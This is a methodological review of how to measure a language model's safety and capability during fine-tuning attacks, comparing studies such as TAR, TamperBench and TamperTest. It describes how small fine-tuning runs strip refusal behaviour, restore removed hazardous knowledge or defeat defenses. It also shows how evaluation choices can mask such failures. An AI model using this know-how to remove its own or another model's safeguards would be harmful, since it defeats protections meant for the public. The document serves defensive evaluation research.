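# Baselines and Evaluation Intervals for Measuring Safety and Capability During Fine-Tuning Attacks

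## Fine-tuning attacks and the curves that measure them

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a language model that removes its safeguards or restores knowledge that its developer took out. To find out how well a model withstands an attack, researchers run the attack themselves. They test the model's safety and general ability before the attack and at points along the way, then plot the scores against the amount of training. The shape of the curve depends on the model and the attack, but also on the starting score the researchers use and how much training they allow between tests. A careless choice of either can hide a collapse in the scores or make it look as if one happened when it didn't.

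Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can mount such an attack. So can customers of a fine-tuning service, who upload a file of example conversations and get access to a modified model, but not to its weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) described and tested both routes in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

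A fine-tuning service can screen what customers upload and withdraw a model that goes wrong, but nobody can recall weights that are already on the internet. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defense (extra training that the developer adds to resist the attack) can only make the attack harder. If that is right, it is more useful to measure how much training it takes to break a safeguard than to ask whether the safeguard survives an unlimited attack, and this requires a curve that tracks the model's safety over the course of the attack.

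Safeguards also fail without an attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model to an ordinary task and loses the safeguards as a side effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, and 84 of the 138 resulting models complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before. General instruction data caused most of the loss of refusal, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged. This complicates the use of a control run, meaning the same training procedure with harmless data, because compliance may rise there too.

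### How training proceeds

Each step of fine-tuning takes a small group of examples (a batch), computes how improbable the desired answers are under the model, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Cao and colleagues ran 200 steps with batches of 8, so each of their models trained on 1,600 examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a series of attacks with as few as 100 harmless examples, in batches of 20, for five epochs, which is five steps per epoch and 25 steps in all. Papers give the attack budget, the amount of training the attacker carries out, sometimes in examples and sometimes in steps. Comparing the two requires converting one to the other using the batch size and the number of epochs.

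The learning rate usually changes during a run. In the 200-step recipe, it rises from near zero over the first 3% of the steps (the warmup, six steps here) and then falls along a cosine curve until the end (the decay). A safety score that levels off late in a run may therefore have done so only because the updates had become smaller. The same step number can also correspond to different learning rates in different attacks. With this schedule, the learning rate at step 100 is about half its peak in a 200-step run but still close to its peak in a 1,000-step run.

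Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer resources by leaving the released weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Where the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the LoRA version multiplies it by W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter dimension of A and B (the rank) is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable numbers for GPT-3 as a whole. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so BA is also zero and the model answers exactly as it did on release until the first training step.

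The fine-tuning method affects how quickly a model's safety degrades. Guo and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share from 6.2% to 75.4%. LoRA on 100 examples lowered it to 2.4%, but LoRA on 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. A tester who stopped at 100 examples of LoRA would have called the model robust.

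A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, which researchers can load and test later. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Seeds can affect results considerably. When Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same dataset with three different seeds, the resulting models complied with 59%, 34% and 47% of harmful requests.

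### Two things called safety

Researchers use the word "safety" for two different properties, and an attack on one is not an attack on the other.

The first property is refusal: the model declines to help with harmful requests. A common test is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built from 313 forbidden prompts in six categories such as violence and disinformation. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides whether it is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

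score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse and earns a 4 for specificity and a 3 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. This is a harmfulness score, so higher is less safe. Souly and colleagues designed it to respond to willingness and ability together. A refusal scores 0, and so does a page of willing nonsense.

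The second property is ignorance. A developer may try to make a model safe by removing hazardous knowledge from it (unlearning) or by keeping that knowledge out of the training data, so that the model lacks dangerous information even when it complies with a request for it. The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions. The version in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and topics close to it, but not the material itself.

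Safety on WMDP is the error rate, and its practical maximum is 75% because a model that knows nothing still guesses a quarter of the answers correctly. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four recent open models answered between 78% and 86% of the biology questions correctly, which would put their safety by this measure at 14% to 22%. Li and colleagues point out that a model with low accuracy probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, but one with high accuracy may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires.

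A model can do well on one property and badly on the other. Of those four models, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and the other three refused none, so refusal training seems to have very little effect on a WMDP score. And when training on harmless examples is enough to make a model give harmful answers, the model must already have had the content of those answers before the training.

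### Why safety needs a capability score beside it

Capability tests measure the model's general abilities. The standard one is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports a score of 34.5% for people without special training and estimates 89.8% for experts.

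A safety score can be badly misleading without a capability score beside it. In full fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues, training Llama on 100 harmless examples raised its rate of unsafe answers to 75.4%, and a separate run on 5,000 examples ended at a similar 71.2%. The first model would be much more useful to an attacker, because it still scored 55% on MMLU, down from 69%, while the second scored 28%, barely better than guessing.

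A loss of capability can also distort the safety score, in a direction that depends on the test. A model that outputs gibberish scores 0 on StrongREJECT, which makes it look perfectly safe. On WMDP it guesses, so it appears to have forgotten everything dangerous. Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions until it answered nearly everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard, the safety classifier they used as a judge, labeled many of those letters unsafe. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability.

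### Baseline, interval and curve

The step-zero baseline is the released model's safety and capability scores before any attack step, measured with the same tests that the researchers use during the attack. Researchers need it because models have very different scores before an attack. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the untouched Llama complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and the untouched Ministral-8B with 24%, so the 28% that Ministral reached after one run was a rise of only four percentage points. The tests must match because scores also depend on the test setup. Qi and colleagues got different starting scores from the same untouched GPT-3.5 Turbo when they used different system prompts. A baseline borrowed from another paper, with its own prompts and judge, could easily add a drop to the curve between step zero and the first checkpoint that the attack did not cause.

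The evaluation interval is the number of training steps between two successive tests. Plotting the safety or capability scores against the amount of attack training gives the degradation curve. Cao and colleagues tested 40 of their runs at steps 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests had risen by a median of 9 points at step 25, 18 at step 50, 20 at step 100 and 22 at step 200. Most of the increase came in the first quarter of the training. Endpoint-only evaluation, which tests only before the attack and after its last step, would have found the same 22-point increase but not when it happened.

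Unlike that curve, some safety curves are non-monotone, meaning that they reverse direction, as when safety falls and then recovers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and tested them after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer again. For the two largest models, the final rate was close to that of the untouched model, so comparing only the start and finish would have shown almost no change. The cause of the recovery is still unclear, but it may be less surprising given that Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to restore refusal after a 100-example run, which suggests that fine-tuning had overridden the behavior without erasing it.

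A hypothetical 500-step attack illustrates how the evaluation interval affects such a curve. Safety is measured as 1 minus the StrongREJECT score, so higher is safer. The released model scores 0.95. Safety falls to 0.40 at step 30, recovers to 0.94 by step 80, then drops to 0.20 at step 350 and stays there.

| Steps tested | Number of tests | Safety scores | What a reader concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
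| 0 and 500 | 2 | 0.95, 0.20 | The safeguard fails somewhere within 500 steps |
| Every 100 | 6 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.20, 0.20 | The safeguard holds for 300 steps and fails by step 400 |
| Every 10 | 51 | 0.95 through step 20, 0.40 at step 30, 0.94 at step 80, 0.20 from step 350 | The safeguard fails by step 30, recovers, and fails for good at step 350 |

The conclusion from steps 0 and 500 is vague but true, although a reader might wrongly infer a slow decline by joining the two points with a straight line. Testing every 100 steps is worse because it gives a precise but wrong figure. An attacker can stop training early, and one who saves the checkpoint at step 30 has an unsafe model after a tenth of the training that the safeguard supposedly withstands. The error also distorts comparisons. A rival defense that fails once, at step 250, would look weaker on the 100-step schedule, although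 it holds out about eight times as long.

Testing every 10 steps shows that the early fall happens between steps 20 and 30. It cannot locate the fall more precisely, and it could miss a dip that begins and ends between two tests. With all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, 51 tests require generating and judging 15,963 answers, compared with 626 for the two endpoints alone. More tests also increase the chance of getting a low score by luck, though luck is unlikely to explain low scores at steps 30, 40 and 50 in a row.

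Even on the densest evaluation schedule, StrongREJECT alone can't show whether the recovery at step 80 is real, because it scores both refusals and nonsense as 0. If MMLU is 68% at that step, the same as at step zero, the model has gone back to refusing. If MMLU has dropped to 27%, the model has probably stopped making sense.

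## Testing only before and after the attack: TAR and TamperBench

Two large studies tested models only before and after each attack. One evaluated a defense called TAR in 2024, and the other, TamperBench, evaluated 21 models in 2026. In both, the researchers spent their effort on trying many attacks instead of following any one closely.

### TAR's original evaluation

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first applied ordinary unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reduced its accuracy on hazardous questions to near chance. They then trained it for 750 more rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measured how well the attack worked, and adjusted the pre-attack weights to make the same attack less effective.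 Another term in the objective penalized changes in how the model handled harmless text.

They made separate models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and ran 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the others. The attacks differed in training text, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and a few used LoRA. By default, an attack lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the rehearsals. At the usual batch size of 64, that is 32,000 training samples. They ran each attack with three seeds and averaged the results. The table compares TAR with the undefended model and with LLMU, an earlier unlearning method. Lower WMDP accuracy is safer, and random guessing scores 25%.

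| Field | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
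| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

LLMU and TAR look almost equally safe on biology before the attack, but their scores are 26 points apart after it. Testing once before and once after the attack is enough to find this gap, which is the main result.

These averages can hide the most effective attacks. An average of 35.2% over 26 attacks would also result if 20 attacks left the model at 28% and six brought it to about 59%, and a real attacker would use one of the six. During development, a version of TAR trained without rehearsals of a two-stage attack (harmless text in one stage, hazardous text in the other) averaged 44.9% over all attacks but 58.7% on the two-stage ones. Adding that attack to the rehearsals lowered the two figures to 35.2% and 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues' plots of individual attacks show that the final version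 held against most of them, but less reliably against LoRA and some learning rates.

The table also omits MMLU accuracy after the attack. Where TAR kept WMDP accuracy low, general accuracy after the attack was also low, so some of the low WMDP scores may come from models that had become worse at everything. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the loss of general accuracy the attacker's problem, which seems partly fair, since an attacker left with a broken model has failed.

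### A defense that worked only for the first few steps

While designing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues tried a training objective from earlier research that pushed up the attacker's loss. This loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the attacker's text, and the attacker's fine-tuning lowers it. In the 64-step simulated attacks, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps but stayed low at the later ones, so the simulated attacker recovered quickly.

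TAR replaced its earlier objective with one that maximizes entropy, which means spreading the model's next-word predictions as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. By the end of training, entropy stayed high across all 64 steps.

Tests limited to the first few steps would have made the older objective look like a great success, but a test at step 64 would have exposed its failure. A late endpoint can therefore be much better than a single early checkpoint, even though it would have missed the early spike that showed what was going wrong. These results describe the attacker's loss during simulated attacks, not the WMDP scores of a finished model, but there is no obvious reason a safety score couldn't follow the same pattern.

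### TamperBench: many attacks, one final test each

Hossain and colleagues used the two-test design on a much larger scale in TamperBench. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings, for a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs.

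Each run ended with StrongREJECT and 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Hossain and colleagues discarded any run whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by more than 10% of the untampered model's score, then kept the most harmful of the rest. The highest StrongREJECT score across all nine attacks exceeded 0.74 for every model, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. For TAR it was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Without the capability limit, the version of Qwen3-8B selected as most harmful under full fine-tuning would have been one whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

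The search varies the length of training, with trials of 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. It can therefore test a model at its most dangerous even if that point comes after 64 steps and the model is incoherent after 1,024. This removes one of the usual objections to testing only at the end.

TamperBench doesn't produce a degradation curve, however. The 64-step trial and the 512-step trial may have different learning rates and prompt formats, and even with the same settings, a short run whose learning rate decays to zero differs from the beginning of a long one. The search also selects for harmfulness, not speed. If one model reaches 0.85 after 16 steps and 0.86 after 1,024, the benchmark records 0.86, and the model looks no weaker than one that needed all 1,024 steps to reach that score.

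Any endpoint score also depends on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a weakened attack that ran for at most 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defense they had tuned this way ended at 0.82 or higher. The two attacks differ in length and data, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the extra steps.

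### The argument for a step-zero baseline

There is an argument for testing the released model even though the attacker only cares about the final one. It has four premises.

*A score measured after an attack reflects both the damage from the attack and the weakness the model already had.* In TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.64 before any attack, compared with 0.31 for its base model. The Instruct model's worst score after tampering, 0.90, is among the highest in the benchmark, but most of that harmfulness was present at release.

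Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR meant to protect refusal, and its results show how much the conclusions can depend on the baseline. They measured how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, succeeded before and after fine-tuning on 541 harmful conversations.

| Model | Jailbreak success before attack | After attack, average | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
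| Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 57.8 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 32.5 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 83.4 |

TAR is the safest of the three by final score. The baseline shows that before the attack it was more than twice as easy to jailbreak as the ordinary model, which matters for everyone who uses the model as released. TAR's rise is smaller partly because it started out less safe, so reporting only the rise would also be misleading. It is best to report the scores before and after the attack, from which readers can calculate the rise.

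A defense can reduce a model's capability before any attack begins. The biology version of TAR lost 12.6 points on MMLU. In TamperBench, the untampered TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Measuring this loss requires two baselines, one for the defended model and one for the model it was made from. With only the undefended baseline, a tester who saw an attacked TAR model score 0.17 would blame the attack for a loss that the defense had caused.

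*A limit on lost capability needs a starting score.* TamperBench's 10% rule is relative to the untampered model's score, so an error in measuring that score shifts the limit for all 40 trials.

The tests at step zero have to match the later ones, because the change between two scores is due to the attack only if nothing else changed between the tests.

If all four are true, researchers need a matched step-zero test to know what an attack did or whether a defense's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They don't need one to find out how dangerous the attacked model is. Representation Rerouting had by far the best baseline in the table but the worst result after the attack, so a good baseline doesn't show that a model will be safe once attacked.

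### A relative and an absolute limit compared

TAR's low starting score makes it a good test of the 10% rule. A tester who wants to exclude attacks that ruin the model could limit the fall in score to 10% of the starting score or to 10 percentage points.

| Limit | Undefended model, starting at 0.45 | TAR, starting at 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the starting score | May fall to 0.405 (25 of 560 questions) | May fall to 0.162 (10 questions) |
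| 10 percentage points | May fall to 0.35 (56 questions) | May fall to 0.08 (56 questions) |

For TAR, the limit in percentage points is useless because it allows scores as low as 0.08, which is below what guessing would give. The relative limit can exclude trials, but it is very tight. It permits a fall of 1.8 points, while the standard error of a score of 0.18 on 560 questions is about 1.6 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of this noise, but chance could still determine whether a trial counts.

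A more basic problem is that the relative limit can accept a model as weak as those it is meant to exclude. Qwen3-8B at 18% is an example of those damaged models, and TAR starts at 18%. An attack that leaves TAR at 18% passes the limit, and its harmfulness score counts in full.

A fixed floor for all models, say 0.405, would avoid this, but the untampered TAR model is already below it. An attack on TAR would then have to raise the model's capability to count as successful, and TAR would look extremely resistant because it was damaged to begin with. A relative limit tests whether the attack broke the model, while a floor tests whether the attacker ends up with something useful. Publishing the capability scores lets readers apply either.

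Even the 0.18 partly reflects how the answers were graded. The TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the chosen option instead, and the automatic grader marked these as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model as the grader, the score rose to 0.24, which would raise the relative limit from 0.162 to 0.216. Under the original grader, an attack that happened to teach the model to answer with a letter would appear to have made it more capable.

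### How a mismatched baseline creates a false change

The prompt template, the fixed text around a user's message, can change a safety score more than an attack does. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) sent 400 harmful requests to an untouched Llama 2 chat model using five templates. The share that got a fully harmful answer was 0% with Meta's recommended safety prompt, 2.75% in a plain chat format and 16.25% in a format made for a different model. A researcher who used the safety prompt at step zero and the other model's format afterwards would report a 16.25-point rise in fully harmful answers even if no training had taken place.

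The error can also hide damage. After fine-tuning on school mathematics in the plain chat format, the rate of fully harmful answers in that format rose from 2.75% to 11%. With the safety prompt, the same fine-tuned model gave fully harmful answers to only 1.08% of requests. Comparing that figure with the 2.75% baseline would suggest that the training had made the model safer. TamperBench's search treats the template as one of the attack's settings, so a strict comparison would require testing the untampered model with the winning trial's template too.

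Measured safety also depends on how the model generates its answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. Turning thinking mode on, with the weights unchanged, raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

Limiting the length of replies can distort the judging. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cut replies off at 128 tokens. An AI judge's verdicts differed from human labels on 27.9% of the replies that reached the cutoff but on only 12.9% of the others. Many of the truncated replies opened like a refusal and had just begun to comply when they were cut off. If a tester allowed longer replies after step zero, the judge might see more harmful content even though the model's behavior was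 the same.

Kaya mainly studied numerical precision. Weights usually take 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits saves memory. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. So a tester who ran the released model at 16 bits and the attacked checkpoints at 4 could miss a 10-point rise in compliance. No standard correction is available, because the effect varies between models. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often at 4 bits than at 16 (24.2% against 18.0%), while Llama-3.2-3B showed no change.

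Kaya compared the two versions of each model prompt by prompt, which is a good way to check a suspected shift. Llama complied with 54 prompts only at 16 bits and 13 only at 4 bits, a net difference of 41 out of 400. Single prompts would have been much less informative. Rounding to 8 bits left the overall rates about the same, but it changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts in the test with supplied openings.

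Even identical weights at the same precision can give different scores on different hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that answers varied even when models always picked the most probable next token. This happens because computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many prompts they process at once. A tiny difference can swap the two most probable tokens, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Over 12 hardware setups, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation.

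Careful matching doesn't help if the baseline measures the wrong property. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, and after the attack it beat the human experts. Much of that rise may reflect knowledge the model already had. Wallace and colleagues also trained a version only to stop refusing, which is a much better baseline for measuring what the attack taught the model.

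### When two tests are enough

Endpoint-only evaluation takes less compute, which leaves more for running other attacks. If TamperBench used all 313 StrongREJECT prompts on each of its 6,720 fine-tuning runs, testing only the final models would take about 2.1 million answers. Testing each run ten times would take 21 million, unless the researchers cut the search to a tenth of its size. The wide search is probably a better use of compute for finding the worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues found a weakness in their early version of TAR by trying a different kind of attack, and testing more checkpoints during the earlier attacks might never have revealed it.

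Two tests are also enough when a decision depends on one fixed model. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product and will deploy only the result has little need to know how the model behaved halfway through. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was similar. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether a well-funded attacker could make it more dangerous than the models already available. Their attacked models performed below OpenAI's o3 overall, and on biology they were at most slightly ahead of other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release, and how the models changed during training was mostly irrelevant. However, the cybersecurity attack did require some testing during training, because they used a separate set of problems to decide when to stop.

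Testing only before and after an attack can't show when a safeguard failed, and it hid LLMU's very early failure. For one attack on the LLMU biology model, Tamirisa and colleagues also plotted the attacker's loss throughout the run. The loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the level at which WMDP accuracy recovers, so the attacker needed less than a twenty-fifth of the training that a reader might infer from the final score.

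The timing of the last test can also decide which of two defenses looks better. When Tamirisa and colleagues shortened TAR's rehearsed attacks from 64 steps to 32, 16 or 8, the attacker's loss in a real attack stayed high for less time before dropping. All four versions would look resistant if the final test came before the earliest drop, and all might look like failures if it came after the latest.

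## Testing at step zero and every 100 steps: TamperTest

To find out when a safeguard fails, evaluators can pause the attack at regular intervals and rerun the tests. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested eleven open models before the attack and after every 100 steps. It then reduced each pair of safety and capability curves to one number, the tamper resistance integral, and used that number to rank the models.

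TamperTest objects that endpoint-only evaluation treats very different models as equal. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. This is a good reason to test during the attack, but testing every 100 steps shows only that the second model failed somewhere between steps 0 and 100. A model that failed at step 5 could get the same six scores as one that failed at step 95, which takes 19 times as much training to break.

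### One attack recipe for eleven models

Eight of the models are ordinary releases with no added defense: Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, three Llama models from Meta and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The other three are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different defense. One uses TAR, and another uses Representation Rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous content. The third uses latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to behave safely while its internal states are disturbed.

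The four attacks differ in their training text. One uses biology papers from a large public text collection, another uses synthetic conversations about biology, and a third uses the hazardous biology texts that accompany WMDP. The fourth starts with harmless text and switches to hazardous text partway through. All four update every weight for 500 steps, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 8.

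TamperTest's 500-step attack uses 4,000 examples. The default attack by Tamirisa and colleagues also lasted 500 steps, but it used 32,000 examples because its batches held 64. TamperTest's first checkpoint after the baseline therefore corresponds to about step 12 of their attack if we count examples, or step 100 if we count weight updates. Neither conversion is clearly right, because the damage probably depends on both the number of examples and the number of updates.

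The study used 44 fine-tuning runs, compared with 6,720 for TamperBench, which searched for the most harmful settings for each model. Dahlgren and Muhamed gave every model the same recipe. This makes the curves easier to compare, but a model may resist the attack only because the recipe doesn't suit it.

Each test has 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. WMDP's biology questions measure safety. Average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science) measures capability. The MMLU questions cover abstract algebra, astronomy, machine learning, philosophy and world history. Leaving biology out of the MMLU questions is sensible, since a defense that removes hazardous biology knowledge may also remove some that is harmless. Every test uses the same questions, so harder questions can't explain a drop in score.

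### How the configuration sets the baseline

A user of TamperTest sets the schedule with one line in a configuration file:

`evaluation_intervals: [0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100]`

Each entry is the number of training steps before the next test. The first entry, 0, produces the step-zero baseline, and the others produce tests at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500.

The entries are gaps between tests, not step numbers, so the zero is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, the run would still produce five normal-looking tests. But if the safeguard collapsed in the first 100 steps, the curve would start low and stay low, making the model look weak but stable.

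The gaps between tests don't have to be equal. The list [0, 10, 10, 30, 50, 100, 100, 200] also covers 500 steps, with tests at steps 0, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500. This schedule has two more tests than the original, but it would distinguish a failure at step 5 from one at step 95.

### From two curves to one number

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each step t, which gives the model's tamper resistance score, or TRS:

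TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

where safety is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values don't quite match this formula. A model with a constant TRS of 0.3 would have an area of 150 over 500 steps, but the published TRIs run from 0.145 to 0.358. They make sense if the area is divided by the length of the run:

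TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The TRI is the average TRS during the attack. A model that guessed every answer would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a TRI of about 0.19. A model that knew no hazardous biology but answered 70% of the general questions correctly would score about 0.53. Most of the useful range lies between these two values.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before integrating, because multiplying the averages can overstate the score of a model that is never both safe and capable at the same time. Suppose that a model has a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.2 in the first half of an attack, and that the two values swap in the second half. Both averages are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. But the model's TRS is 0.16 throughout the attack, so its TRI is 0.16.

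Six tests give only six points on the curve, so the area between them has to be estimated. The usual method is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighboring points with straight lines. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Safety | Capability | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
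| 500 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The average TRS in the first interval is (0.42 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.39. The averages for the other four are 0.325, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.235. All the intervals have the same length, so the TRI is the mean of the five averages, 0.312. Without the baseline, the same calculation over steps 100 to 500 would give about 0.29.

Swapping the scores at steps 200 and 300 would leave the TRI unchanged, because an average doesn't depend on order. The TRI also rises when a model's score recovers after a fall, although an attacker can keep the checkpoint from the low point.

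### How much area the six tests can miss

If the curve never rises, the trapezoid rule's error over one interval is at most h(a − b)/2, where h is the number of steps in the interval and a and b are the TRS at its start and end. The true curve stays between a and b, so the true area lies between hb and ha, and the trapezoid rule gives the midpoint of that range, h(a + b)/2.

Each interval starts at the score where the previous one ended, so the separate drops add up to the total drop, f(0) − f(T), where f is the TRS curve. Adding up the errors and dividing by T gives

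largest error = h (f(0) − f(T)) / (2T)

With an interval of 100 steps, a run of 500 steps and a total drop of 0.2, this is 100 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.02.

Suppose that each of the two models in Dahlgren and Muhamed's argument has a TRS of 0.40 until it fails and 0.20 afterwards. If the first fails just after the test at step 400, its true TRI is 0.36, but the six tests give 0.38. If the second fails at step 50, the tests give 0.22, which is also its true TRI. But they would also give 0.22 if it failed at step 5, when the true value is 0.202, or at step 95, when it is 0.238. So the measured TRI easily separates an early failure from a late one but can't rank two failures that both happen before the test at step 100.

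Testing every 50 steps would halve the largest error and require 11 tests. If the whole drop happens between steps 0 and 100, one extra test at step 50 reduces the error just as much, because flat intervals contribute no error. A tester who has kept closely spaced checkpoints can therefore first find the interval that contains the drop, then test more checkpoints there.

The formula fails if the curve reverses direction. It then needs the sum of all rises and falls, including any between tests, in place of the total drop. If the TRS fell by 0.3 just after step 100 and recovered just before step 200, the true TRI would be almost 0.06 lower than the estimate, and the six scores would not show the drop.

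### The ranking

| Rank | Model | TRI | Lead over next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 | 0.024 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 | 0.013 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 0.004 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 | 0.019 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B with Representation Rerouting | 0.297 | 0.013 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | 0.284 | 0.007 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 | 0.065 |
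| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 | 0.018 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 | 0.049 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 | |

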